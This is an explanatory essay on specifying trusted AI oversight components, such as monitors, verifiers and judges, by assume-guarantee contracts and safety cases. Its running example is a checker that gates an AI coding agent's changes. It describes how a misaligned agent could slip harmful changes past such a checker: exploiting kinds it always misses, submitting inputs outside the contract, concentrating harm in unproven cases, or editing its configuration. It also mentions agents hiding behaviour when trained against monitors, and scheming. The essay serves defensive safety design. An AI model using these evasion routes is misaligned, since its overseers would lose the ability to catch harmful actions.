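# Specifying trusted AI components by what they guarantee

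## Trusted components, guarantees and safety cases

A trusted component is a part of a system whose failure would break the argument that the system is safe. A car's brakes are one example. Plans for overseeing advanced AI contain several, most of them programs or AI models that check the work of a more capable model. These plans often describe a component only by a property, such as accepting only correct answers or missing at most 1% of bad actions. Such a description is a guarantee, a statement of what the component does whenever certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. The guarantee may have been proved, tested or merely assumed. Whether it can support a safety argument depends on the property and on what the description leaves out.

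Suppose a software company has an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, working on its product. The agent submits 10,000 code changes a month. A checker passes or blocks each one, and the company merges every change that passes into the product without further review. A few changes may be harmful, such as one that opens a back door or one that switches off a log. The company would like to rely on the claim "the checker catches harmful changes".

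That could mean that the checker never misses a harmful change. Every change that passes is then harmless, no matter who wrote it or how many changes there are. Logicians call such a checker sound, meaning that everything it accepts is correct.

It could also mean that the checker misses few on average. If $D$ is the mix of changes that the agent normally submits, the guarantee is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{checker passes } x \mid x \text{ is harmful}] \le 0.01.$$

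If 100 of the month's 10,000 changes are harmful, the company should expect to merge at most about one of them.

Or it could mean that the checker misses few even when the agent is trying to get one through. Now the bound has to hold for every strategy $s$ in some set $S$ of strategies open to the agent, including the worst:

$$\max_{s \in S}\ \Pr_{x \sim s}[\text{checker passes } x \mid x \text{ is harmful}] \le 0.01.$$

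People can easily underestimate the gap between a checker's average and worst-case miss rates. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of harmful change, and a checker always misses ten of them and catches the rest. Its average miss rate is 1%. But if an agent finds one of those ten kinds and submits no other kind of harmful change, the same checker will miss all of that agent's harmful changes.

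The 1% figure could mean three things. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 monthly changes are harmful. If 1% of *harmful changes* pass, the company merges about one harmful change a month. If 1% of *merged changes* are harmful, it merges about a hundred. If the checker gives the wrong verdict on 1% of *all changes*, it may be blocking nothing, because a checker that passes everything is wrong only about the 100 harmful changes. A checker that blocks everything satisfies the first two readings, so the company also needs some guarantee about harmless changes.

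### Monitors, verifiers, reward models and judges

The checker in the example is a monitor, a component that examines a system's behaviour in use and flags or blocks some of it. Other trusted components operate earlier, while developers are training the agent.

A verifier is a program that tests an answer against an exact standard, for example by checking a mathematical proof line by line. Developers can use one at the merge gate or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. No such program exists for most of what people want from a model, so developers use a reward model, a learned model that scores outputs and is usually trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers.

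A judge is a person or a model that decides between answers or arguments. The best-known setting is debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output and the judge decides which is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but if a second AI points to a possible flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

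These roles overlap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge model labels a stronger model's answers, and its verdict becomes the training reward. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer, and in the debate version also a critic's argument. Shah and colleagues use the term "judge models" for all cheap AI overseers, including judges and reward models in training and monitors in deployment. Careful human oversight of every action would be too expensive, so a cheaper AI does most of it, and that AI will typically be weaker than the system it oversees. They therefore want it to cope with unfamiliar situations, recognise when it is unsure and pass the case to a more expensive overseer, and not collude with the system it is watching.

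Using one model both at the merge gate and in training is convenient, but its mistakes have different effects in each. A miss at the gate lets one bad change into the product, while rewarding a bad change in training teaches the agent to produce more like it. Shah and colleagues also warn that training against a monitor may lead the AI to hide its bad behaviour instead of dropping it, which would make the monitor unreliable in deployment. A miss rate measured at the gate is no evidence of what happens when an agent is trained against the same model for thousands of steps.

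Weak components may also be useful. Shah and colleagues observe that a misaligned agent can carry on with a bad behaviour only if the judge misses it reliably. A judge that catches the behaviour half the time is probably enough to train it away, or to expose the agent in deployment. That miss rate might be acceptable to a company that would shut the agent down at the first confirmed flag, but it would be useless to one that cannot tolerate a single back door.

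### Trusted and trustworthy

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definitions, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson gives the example of an NSA employee who sells secret key material to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet. If the sale was unauthorised, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy.

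*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces how the meanings of "trusted" and "trustworthy" converged. In 1985 the US Department of Defense defined a "trusted computing base" as all the hardware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a computer's security policy. Gollmann describes trusted components as "those that can hurt you"; engineers in the 1980s reserved "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not. Later an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, defined its "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because their misbehaviour cannot be detected. The next sentence of its glossary turned to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, so a reader could easily mistake the requirement that these components behave well for evidence that they will.

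AI safety researchers use the term "untrusted monitoring" when the monitor is a model that may itself be misaligned. "Untrusted" here describes how much evidence there is that the model behaves well. The term is confusing because the monitor is still a trusted component in the security sense, since the safety argument fails if the monitor fails.

Calling the company's checker trusted, then, means that it needs evidence; the label itself is no reason to rely on it. The mechanism that stops changes from reaching the product without passing the checker needs evidence too. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have wanted three properties from this sort of gate: nobody can tamper with it, nothing can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A company could plausibly arrange the first two for a checker built on a large language model. The third is not currently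 possible, which is a large part of why people describe such a checker from the outside.

### Describing a part by what it does

Specifying the checker by mechanism means stating how it works: which model it runs, what instructions it gives that model, and at what score it blocks a change. Specifying it by property means stating only what is true of its verdicts.

The second way comes from the mathematics of program proof. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation $P\{Q\}R$, which means that if $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, then $R$ will be true when it finishes. Programmers now call $P$ the precondition and $R$ the postcondition. One of the paper's examples divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder $r = x$ and a quotient $q = 0$, and while $y \le r$ it subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$.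 Hoare proves that at the end $r < y$ and $x = r + y \times q$. If $x = 17$ and $y = 5$, the loop runs three times and leaves a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Long division is faster and has the same property, so anyone whose own proof relies only on that property can swap one program for the other and keep the proof. In Hoare's words, "it will always be valid to replace any subroutine by another" that meets the same criterion of correctness.

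Hoare cautioned that the notation covers only runs that finish. If $y$ is 0, the division program keeps subtracting 0 forever, and it never violates its guarantee because it never finishes. He also cautioned that the rules assume evaluating an expression has no side effects, meaning that it changes nothing elsewhere in the machine. In both cases the user can be badly served even though the guarantee is true.

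*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) made this into a working method for programmers, built into the language Eiffel. Meyer compares a software contract to one with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than two metres, and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes the client nothing. Software parts divide responsibility the same way. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and if the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the bug is in the part. Meyer advises against having both sides test the same condition, because redundant tests add complexity, which makes errors more likely.

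This division of blame works better between colleagues than between adversaries. Meyer writes of a contract "between honest parties", but the party that calls the company's checker is the agent, which the company can't assume is honest. Suppose the checker's guarantee assumes that every change arrives as readable source code, and the agent submits a compiled file. By Meyer's rule the agent is at fault, but the guarantee doesn't cover the file, so the company is unprotected. Something other than the agent has to enforce the assumption, perhaps a filter that rejects everything except source code, and that filter becomes another trusted component.

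Engineers have been slow to apply contracts to learned components. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) reviewed 288 studies gathered in July 2023 and found two that applied contracts to components based on deep or reinforcement learning. More recently, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies a contract to an AI agent's tool calls, under which the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. For physical systems with learned components, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends contracts that allow for probabilities and sets of possible values, so that later stages do not treat a neural network's uncertain prediction as certain.

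Specifying components by their properties has considerable advantages for AI oversight. Developers replace their models every few months, and a company whose safety argument uses only the checker's miss rate can install a new checker, gather new evidence for that number, and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. Researchers can also look for flaws in an argument before anyone has built the component. In much of the theory of debate, researchers work out what would follow if a judge could reliably settle small questions, and Shah and colleagues list as one of debate's merits that the work can start before superhuman systems exist. Most importantly, nobody has to understand a large model's internals. In 2025 the same team considered the field far from being able to analyse a model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, so a safety argument that requires such an analysis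 may not be possible for a long time.

A component could have every property in its description and still make the system fail because of something the description omits.

### Safety cases

A safety case is the standard way to argue that trusted components can be relied on. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and that makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted it.

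*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out a common notation. At the top stands a claim about the system. Arguments link it to smaller claims, and those in the end to evidence. For the code checker, a very small case might be:

- Claim: on average, at most one harmful change a month reaches the product.
- Argument: the agent submits at most 100 harmful changes a month, and the checker passes at most 1% of them.
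- Evidence: in a test on 1,000 harmful changes, the checker passed four.

If the 1,000 test changes were random draws from the harmful changes that the agent submits, four misses imply, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 1%.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would cast doubt on a claim in the case. Whoever writes the case has to look for defeaters and answer them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts them by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater challenges the claim itself. For example, an audit might find five harmful changes in an average month's merged code. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, as when half of the test changes turn out to be near-copies of one another. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, human testers may have written those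 1,000 changes, and the agent's harmful changes may look nothing like them.

A more serious gap in the small case is that no evidence supports the figure of 100 harmful changes. If the agent turned against the company and made all 10,000 of its changes harmful, a checker with a true miss rate of 1% would let through 100 of them. The argument therefore depends on the agent making few harmful changes. By the definition, this makes the agent itself a trusted component, although the company installed the checker so that it wouldn't have to trust the agent. A sound checker would remove that dependence, but a guaranteed miss rate, even one that holds against the agent's best efforts, does not unless something else limits the number of attempts.

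Safety engineers have a broader complaint about how AI researchers use the method. Feakins and colleagues object to arguments that begin only when the finished model is ready for release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes failed to crash. They also object to splitting the case into separate pieces, such as one for pretraining, since the stages of development affect one another. Both objections are directly relevant to specifying components by their properties, since this makes it natural to test the finished component and argue about it separately. The objections are stronger where components share a cause of failure, such as an agent and a checker that learned from the same data, and weaker against a proof that a checker is sound, since the proof holds however the checker was developed.

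Many companies cannot trace how the parts were developed, because they buy the model from someone else. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar case, in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI coding agent to write product code for robots that work alongside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the purchased model that they could build into their own, but the leading developers do not currently provide one. The company therefore has to work out for itself what it needs from the model and from the checker, and under what conditions it can expect to get it.

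## What a contract for a component says

Companies that build cars and aircraft have the same problem, because they install subsystems that other firms designed. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, report that projects often run into trouble with these subsystems because nobody has fully described the conditions in which they will have to work. Their remedy is the assume-guarantee contract, a pair $(A, G)$ in which the assumption $A$ describes the part's surroundings and the guarantee $G$ describes what the part does when the assumption holds. Hoare's preconditions and postconditions are an early version, for programs that run and then stop. Assume-guarantee contracts also cover components that run indefinitely and react to their surroundings, such as a brake controller or a monitor.

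### Satisfying a contract

Formally, $A$ and $G$ are both sets of behaviours. A behaviour is a record of one run as seen from outside, with everything that went into the component and everything that came out. For the company's code checker, one behaviour can simply be a submitted change paired with the verdict on it. The checker is then also a set, $M$, which contains every such pair that it could produce. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, gave the condition for a component to satisfy a contract:

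$$M \cap A \subseteq G$$

In words, every behaviour of the component that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee.

Suppose the checker's contract covers changes of up to 500 lines. Then $A$ contains every pair in which the change has at most 500 lines, and $G$ contains every pair except those in which a harmful change passes.

| Change | Verdict | In $A$? | In $G$? | Does it violate the contract? |
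|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 300 lines | Block | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful, 300 lines | Pass | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful, 800 lines | Pass | No | No | No |
| Harmless, 300 lines | Block | Yes | Yes | No |

If the checker passes a single harmful change of 300 lines, it has broken its contract, but no practical number of correct verdicts can prove that it satisfies the contract. The contract doesn't cover a change of 800 lines, so the checker can let a harmful one into the product and still satisfy it. Because the condition applies to each behaviour separately, it cannot express a requirement that depends on comparing runs, such as that the verdicts leak nothing about a secret key.

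Since the guarantee matters only where the assumption holds, contracts that look different can be equivalent. One supplier might guarantee to block every harmful change, and another to block every harmful change of up to 500 lines. If both assume that changes have at most 500 lines, the same checkers satisfy both contracts. To remove the ambiguity, theorists put contracts into a normal form by adding to $G$ every behaviour outside $A$. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) calls this operation saturation, and notes that it doesn't affect which components or surroundings fit the contract.

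When the contract is in normal form, $G$ is also the most permissive component that satisfies it. For the company, that is a checker that blocks harmful changes of up to 500 lines and may do anything with longer ones. Anyone who relies only on the contract should plan for that checker, however good the real one seems.

### Replacing one checker with another

Refinement is the relation that lets one contract safely replace another. With both contracts in normal form, $(A', G')$ refines $(A, G)$ if

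$$A \subseteq A' \quad \text{and} \quad G' \subseteq G.$$

The replacement assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any component that satisfies the new contract then satisfies the old one too.

Suppose a vendor offers the company a checker for changes of up to 1,000 lines. Every change that met the old limit of 500 also meets the new one, so $A \subseteq A'$. The new guarantee rules out passing any harmful change of up to 1,000 lines, which includes everything the old one ruled out, so $G' \subseteq G$. The company can therefore install the new checker without changing its safety argument. A checker limited to 200 lines meets neither condition. Its contract would allow it to pass a harmful 300-line change, which the old contract forbids.

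Comparing contracts without first putting them in normal form can give the wrong answer. Suppose the old contract covers changes of up to 500 lines and reads "blocks every harmful change", while the new one covers changes of up to 1,000 lines and reads "blocks every harmful change of up to 1,000 lines". Taken literally, the new guarantee is weaker because it lets a harmful change of 2,000 lines pass, so the better checker would seem unfit to replace the worse one. Normal form removes this discrepancy by making it explicit that the old contract guaranteed nothing about a change of 2,000 lines either.

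Refinement protects only what the contract covers. The old checker may have caught most harmful changes of 2,000 lines, and the company's staff may have come to rely on this. Even if the new checker caught none of them, its contract would still refine the old checker's. Benveniste and colleagues recommend contracts because they make hidden assumptions explicit, but a contract can do this only for the assumptions that somebody thinks to write down.

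### Contracts that are too easy to satisfy

The checker that blocks everything satisfies the safety contract whatever the assumption, because all its behaviours lie in $G$. A checker that never produces a verdict also satisfies it, because $M$ is then empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. *OCRA*, in which Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta describe their tool for checking contracts, excludes checkers that never produce a verdict by requiring components to be receptive, meaning able to respond to every input that a legitimate environment might send. The checker that blocks everything also meets this requirement.

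The assumption can also make a contract empty. If no environment could meet $A$, then every component satisfies the contract, including a checker that passes everything. Benveniste and colleagues therefore call a contract compatible only if it has at least one legal environment. An assumption can be possible in principle and still be useless to the buyer. For example, an agent could meet the assumption "The agent never writes code meant to mislead the checker", but a company that bought the checker because it doubts its agent gets almost nothing from a guarantee that depends on this assumption.

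A second contract, for usefulness, can rule out the checker that blocks everything. The company can't simply demand that every harmless change passes, because meeting both that demand and the safety guarantee would require a perfect checker. It might demand this only for changes of up to 200 lines, or let the checker refer hard cases to a person instead of passing or blocking them.

How the company joins the two contracts affects how much of the safety guarantee it keeps. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) distinguishes conjunction from merging. Under conjunction, each guarantee applies whenever its own assumption holds, while under merging, both guarantees apply only when both assumptions hold. Suppose the safety contract covers changes of up to 1,000 lines and the usefulness contract covers changes of up to 200. The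 checker still has to block a harmful change of 600 lines after conjunction, but merging removes the safety guarantee for changes of 201 to 1,000 lines.

### When the assumption fails

Suppose the agent submits a harmful 1,500-line change to a checker with a 1,000-line limit, and the change reaches the product. Who is at fault depends on what kind of assumption the limit was.

In much verification research, an assumption is only a condition: the guarantee applies only if the change is short enough. Cimatti and colleagues note that these assumptions are called "weak" in contract-based design. When one fails, no component has broken its contract, and any fault lies with whoever wrote the safety argument without accounting for long changes.

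In contract-based design itself, the surroundings must meet the assumption, and a component is incompatible with a system where they don't. As with compiled files, the company would need a filter, and the filter would be at fault for the change of 1,500 lines. If a harmful change of 400 lines gets through, the checker is at fault on either reading, because the assumption held.

How far an obligation can be relied on depends on how it is enforced. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that hands some of its steps to a language model, grades the constraints around each call by how strongly the program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint appears in the model's instructions, and nothing verifies it. A code-checked constraint is tested by the program, which rejects or repairs anything that violates it. A capability-bound constraint is one the model cannot violate, for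 example because the program never gives it the relevant tool. The company could ask the agent to keep its changes under 1,000 lines, reject longer ones automatically, or provide a submission form that cannot hold more than 1,000 lines. The contract would state the obligation in the same words in all three cases, but an agent trying to get round the checker could ignore the request.

Software can also assign blame while a system is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a refund agent that relies on a policy service for authorisation data. A supervisor judges the agent and its environment separately, recording invalid authorisation data as a failed assumption and a refund above a valid limit as a violated guarantee. In a live session, either one blocks the action, which is sensible because an improper refund costs the same whoever caused it.

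When the supervisor scores finished sessions, however, it counts a session in which the assumption failed against the surroundings, even if the agent also violated its guarantee. An agent that could make the policy service fail could therefore excuse its own violations, so the rule is safe only for assumptions that the agent cannot influence.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Nobody can currently prove that a large neural network blocks every harmful change, so contracts for learned components usually come with a probability. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, define this for a run $\tau$ drawn at random from a model of the environment. A contract holds with probability at least $p$ if

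$$\Pr[\tau \notin A \ \text{ or } \ \tau \in G] \ge p.$$

This definition counts every run that violates the assumption as a success. If 90% of the agent's changes are longer than 500 lines, a contract that covers only changes of up to 500 lines holds with probability at least 0.9 for any checker, even one that passes everything. A buyer would do better to ask for $\Pr[\tau \in G \mid \tau \in A]$, the success rate among runs that satisfy the assumption.

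ScenicProver is a tool that calculates such a probability for a whole system from evidence about its parts. The evidence can be a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the contract then holds with probability 1. It can also be a set of simulated test runs, from which the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability at a chosen level of confidence. Or the user can assume a figure, perhaps from a manufacturer's data sheet. If two contracts hold with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the tool calculates that both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, even if their failures are related. Two contracts at 99% therefore give at least 98%. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

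One of the two case studies is an automatic emergency brake. The car estimates its distance from the vehicle ahead by taking the median of three sensor readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a learned camera system with no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate, so is the median, however wrong the camera is, because an inaccurate camera reading is then always the highest or lowest of the three.

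Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The favourable conditions made up 35% of the situations in their model, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had shown that the car keeps a safe distance with probability at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55%, which the combined method had exceeded within 15 minutes.

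The other case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Proofs and sensor guarantees covered 53% of the situations, and the lower bound after eight hours rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, at 99.9% confidence. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, whereas the researchers had spent a long time writing the brake proofs by hand. Lean checks every proof, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote it.

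These gains depend on evidence that nobody produced. The researchers assumed the sensors' accuracy in good conditions and assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. All the tests were in simulation. If one of the manufacturers' guarantees is false, the proof about the median is still correct, but the 94.59% figure no longer follows.

The company could try the same method on its checker. It might prove that a documentation change leaves the compiled product identical, and then spend its whole testing budget on the other changes. If 35% of submissions affected only documentation, the calculated bound would improve much as it did for the brake. But a misaligned agent, unlike the weather that defeats a sensor, can deliberately put all its harmful code into changes that the proof doesn't cover, so only the bound for the remaining 65% applies to that agent.

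### A separate guarantee for each situation

A single probability also doesn't show in which situations a component fails. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) give a component a separate guarantee for each situation it may meet, such as rain at night. They tested this on YOLOv12, a neural network that finds objects in pictures, using 10,000 images from a public driving dataset. The table gives their results for detecting people. Recall is the share of the people present that the network detected.

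| Situation | People present | Detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The method starts the count for each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 detections out of 22 give an estimate of 6/24, or 0.25. The uncertainty is the imaginary share of the total, here 2/24, so it is high when there is very little data. For example, the images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. A plain average would give a recall of zero, while CUBICS gives one third with an uncertainty of two thirds.

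Twenty-two people is a small sample, but it is enough to show a real problem. If the detections were independent, a network with a true recall of 0.65 would do this badly less than once in 10,000 attempts. The pooled figure does not reveal this problem. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate guarantees, weighting each situation by how often it occurs, they got the same overall recall of 0.653 but about 21 times as much uncertainty. Pooling had mostly hidden how little was known about the rare situations.

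The approach needs a list of situations, and the list grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any data. Results must also be labeled with the correct situation. When the researchers deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog, the guarantee for fog rose. The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, and it cannot account for conditions that nobody foresaw or that an adversary created. So far, the researchers have tried it only on single components.

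For the code checker, the situations might be programming languages and file types. A separate miss rate for each would show the company which one an agent looking for a weak spot would choose. These rates would help much less with a weakness that appears across many languages and file types. If the checker always misses ten of 1,000 kinds of harmful change, separate rates would reveal this only if somebody thought of those kinds and tested the checker on them.

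### Working back from what the system needs

A company can also start from the other end, with what the product needs, and ask for the least that the checker would have to guarantee. Incer and colleagues give a formula for this, which they call the quotient. If the whole system has to satisfy $(A, G)$ and an existing part satisfies $(A', G')$, then the contract for the missing part is

$$\big(A \cap G',\ \ (G \cap A') \cup \neg(A \cap G')\big),$$

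where $\neg$ means everything outside a set. The missing part may assume whatever the whole system may assume, together with what the existing part guarantees. In return it has to provide what the whole system must guarantee, together with anything that the existing part assumes.

Suppose the company wants no harmful change to reach the product, and already has a filter that stops every change of more than 1,000 lines. The formula then gives a contract under which the checker may assume that every change it receives has at most 1,000 lines, and must block the harmful ones. A less demanding contract would not be enough to meet the company's goal.

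Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing used this approach on a system whose neural network they couldn't analyse. Their paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studies TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network that helps an aeroplane follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance and angle from the line using a camera picture. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

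The team left the network out and modelled only the controller and the plane's movement. They divided distance and angle into three bands each, giving nine possible estimates, and allowed any sequence of estimates, however wrong. An algorithm then found and removed every sequence that could take the plane out of its safe range. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption about the network. Any network that produces only those sequences keeps the modelled plane safe, and no looser requirement would guarantee this.

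The requirement turned out to be much weaker than accuracy. When the plane is to the right of the line and pointing further right, only one of the nine possible estimates is true, but three are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left. The requirement was also small enough for a person to read. The model of the controller and plane had 99 states, while the assumption based on the estimates alone had 7. With finer bands, there were 303 possible estimates, the model grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the calculation took 81.5 seconds.

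Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the requirement, so they proposed enforcing it with a monitor that aborts the run as soon as the estimates leave the safe set. The monitor has access only to the estimates, since the plane has no other source for its true position, so it has to be stricter than one that could compare the estimates with the true position. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, the team confirmed that the modelled plane with this monitor never broke either safety rule. But the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network. With the monitor, the network's errors made the modelled plane less useful rather than unsafe. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the plane stops and whether stopping is itself safe.

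The same reasoning might show that the company needs less than a sound checker. Suppose a nightly audit turns any disabled log back on, and disabling a log is dangerous only if a back door is added the same day. A checker that catches every back door would then be enough, even if it missed every change to the logs. To derive this, the company could treat its agent as the team treated TaxiNet and assume it could submit any change. It would still need a model of what each possible change does to the product. Two short programs provided the equivalent model for a taxiing plane, but nobody has a comparable one for a large software product.

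## When guarantees about parts give a guarantee about the whole

The quotient starts from a contract for the whole system and yields one for a missing part. Composition works in the opposite direction, from the contracts of the parts the company already has to what those parts guarantee together.

With both contracts in normal form, Incer and colleagues give the joint contract as $(A, G)$, where

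$$G = G_1 \cap G_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg G.$$

The whole provides both parts' guarantees. Its assumption allows the behaviours in $A_1 \cap A_2$, which meet both parts' assumptions, and also every behaviour outside $G_1 \cap G_2$. The behaviours outside $G_1 \cap G_2$ never happen while both parts satisfy their contracts, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them. One part can therefore discharge the other's assumption, because the surroundings don't have to provide what the first part already guarantees.

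The company's length filter assumes nothing and guarantees that it forwards no change of more than 1,000 lines. The checker assumes that limit and guarantees that it blocks every harmful change within it. A behaviour now records the submitted change, what the filter forwarded, and the verdict. The checker's assumption fails only in behaviours where the filter forwards a long change, and these lie outside the filter's guarantee. The rule therefore adds them back to the joint assumption, which then contains every behaviour, so no harmful change will pass, whatever the agent submits.

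Assumptions can also pass down a chain. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) describes a car whose drive system assumes that it will keep receiving the command to move. A safety supervisor guarantees those commands, provided that the road keeps clearing. Together, the two components assume only that the road keeps clearing.

### When each part relies on the other

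Suppose instead that each part assumes what the other guarantees. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny programs to show when such circular reasoning is legitimate. One program sets a variable $x$ and can read $y$, and the other sets $y$ and can read $x$. Both variables start at 0, and each program only copies the other's variable into its own, over and over.

The first pair of contracts is "$x$ stays 0 while $y$ stays 0" and "$y$ stays 0 while $x$ stays 0". The programs satisfy these contracts, and when they run together both variables stay at 0. But this doesn't follow from the composition rule alone. If $x$ and $y$ both jumped to 1 at the same moment, both assumptions would be false, so neither contract would be violated. Treated purely as sets of runs, the two contracts imply only that either both variables stay at 0 or neither does.

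Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy found the way out in 1981, and Abadi and Lamport later generalised it. They read the contract one step at a time: if the surroundings satisfy the assumption through step $n$, the component must satisfy its guarantee through step $n+1$. This demands nothing extra of a real component, which can't foresee that its surroundings are about to misbehave. The circle then becomes an ordinary induction:

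- At the first step, both variables are 0.
- If both have been 0 through step $n$, both assumptions have been true through step $n$, so both programs must keep their variables at 0 through step $n+1$.

So neither variable ever changes. For either to change, one program would have to make the first change, which would violate its contract while its assumption was still true. The argument doesn't rely on copying, so it covers any two programs that satisfy these contracts.

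If the contracts are changed to "$x$ becomes 1 at some point if $y$ does" and its mirror image, the copying programs still satisfy them, but both variables stay at 0 forever. The new contracts therefore don't guarantee that both variables become 1. There is no first step at which anything went wrong, and Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

Computer scientists call a requirement like "no harmful change enters the product" a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. A requirement that something good eventually happens, like "somebody eventually reviews every flagged change", is a liveness property. If two departments each promise to review a flagged change once the other has done so, both can keep their promises while nobody reviews anything.

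Circular arguments about liveness can be repaired. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) requires that in every run, each cycle of mutual dependence contain at least one true condition. For the two departments, this could be a rule that security always reviews first. A deadline also works, because a program that fails to act then violates its contract at a definite step. If $x$ must be 1 by step 5 provided that $y$ is, then at step 4 the other program has not yet missed its deadline, so the first program has to act. The copying program doesn't, so it fails its contract even before it is combined with the other program.

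Nothing can repair the plain argument that each part works if the other does, so both work. Abadi and Lamport point out that it would prove anything. Every component, however bad, satisfies a contract whose assumption is the same as its guarantee.

The method works on large systems when used properly. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split a protocol used by the database company MongoDB into components and proved a contract for each one separately. They then combined these proofs into a proof for the whole protocol, which no existing automatic method of this kind could handle in one piece.

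### Interactions that nobody declared

All this reasoning assumes that the parts affect one another only through their declared interfaces. If the agent can edit the checker's configuration file, and no behaviour in the contract records that file, the composition rule still yields a guarantee about the whole, but that guarantee can't be relied on.

*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes aircraft designers' long experience with this premise. In older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had their own computers and exchanged messages. A faulty autopilot could send bad data, but it couldn't stop the flight management system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many such functions on shared computers and networks, where a faulty function could overwrite another's memory, monopolise the processor, or block other messages by transmitting constantly.

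Engineers respond with partitioning, which makes functions that share hardware behave as if each had its own. A small, heavily checked program called a separation kernel divides up the processor, and extra components control when each function may use the network. The file that specifies where each function runs and which functions may communicate with each other takes up many megabytes.

Partitioning on its own guarantees only that information doesn't flow where it shouldn't. Rushby gives the example of a filter that removes secrets from documents before they reach an unclassified network. Partitioning can ensure that nothing bypasses the filter, but not that the filter removes the secrets. Likewise, access controls can force every change through the company's checker, but they can't lower its miss rate.

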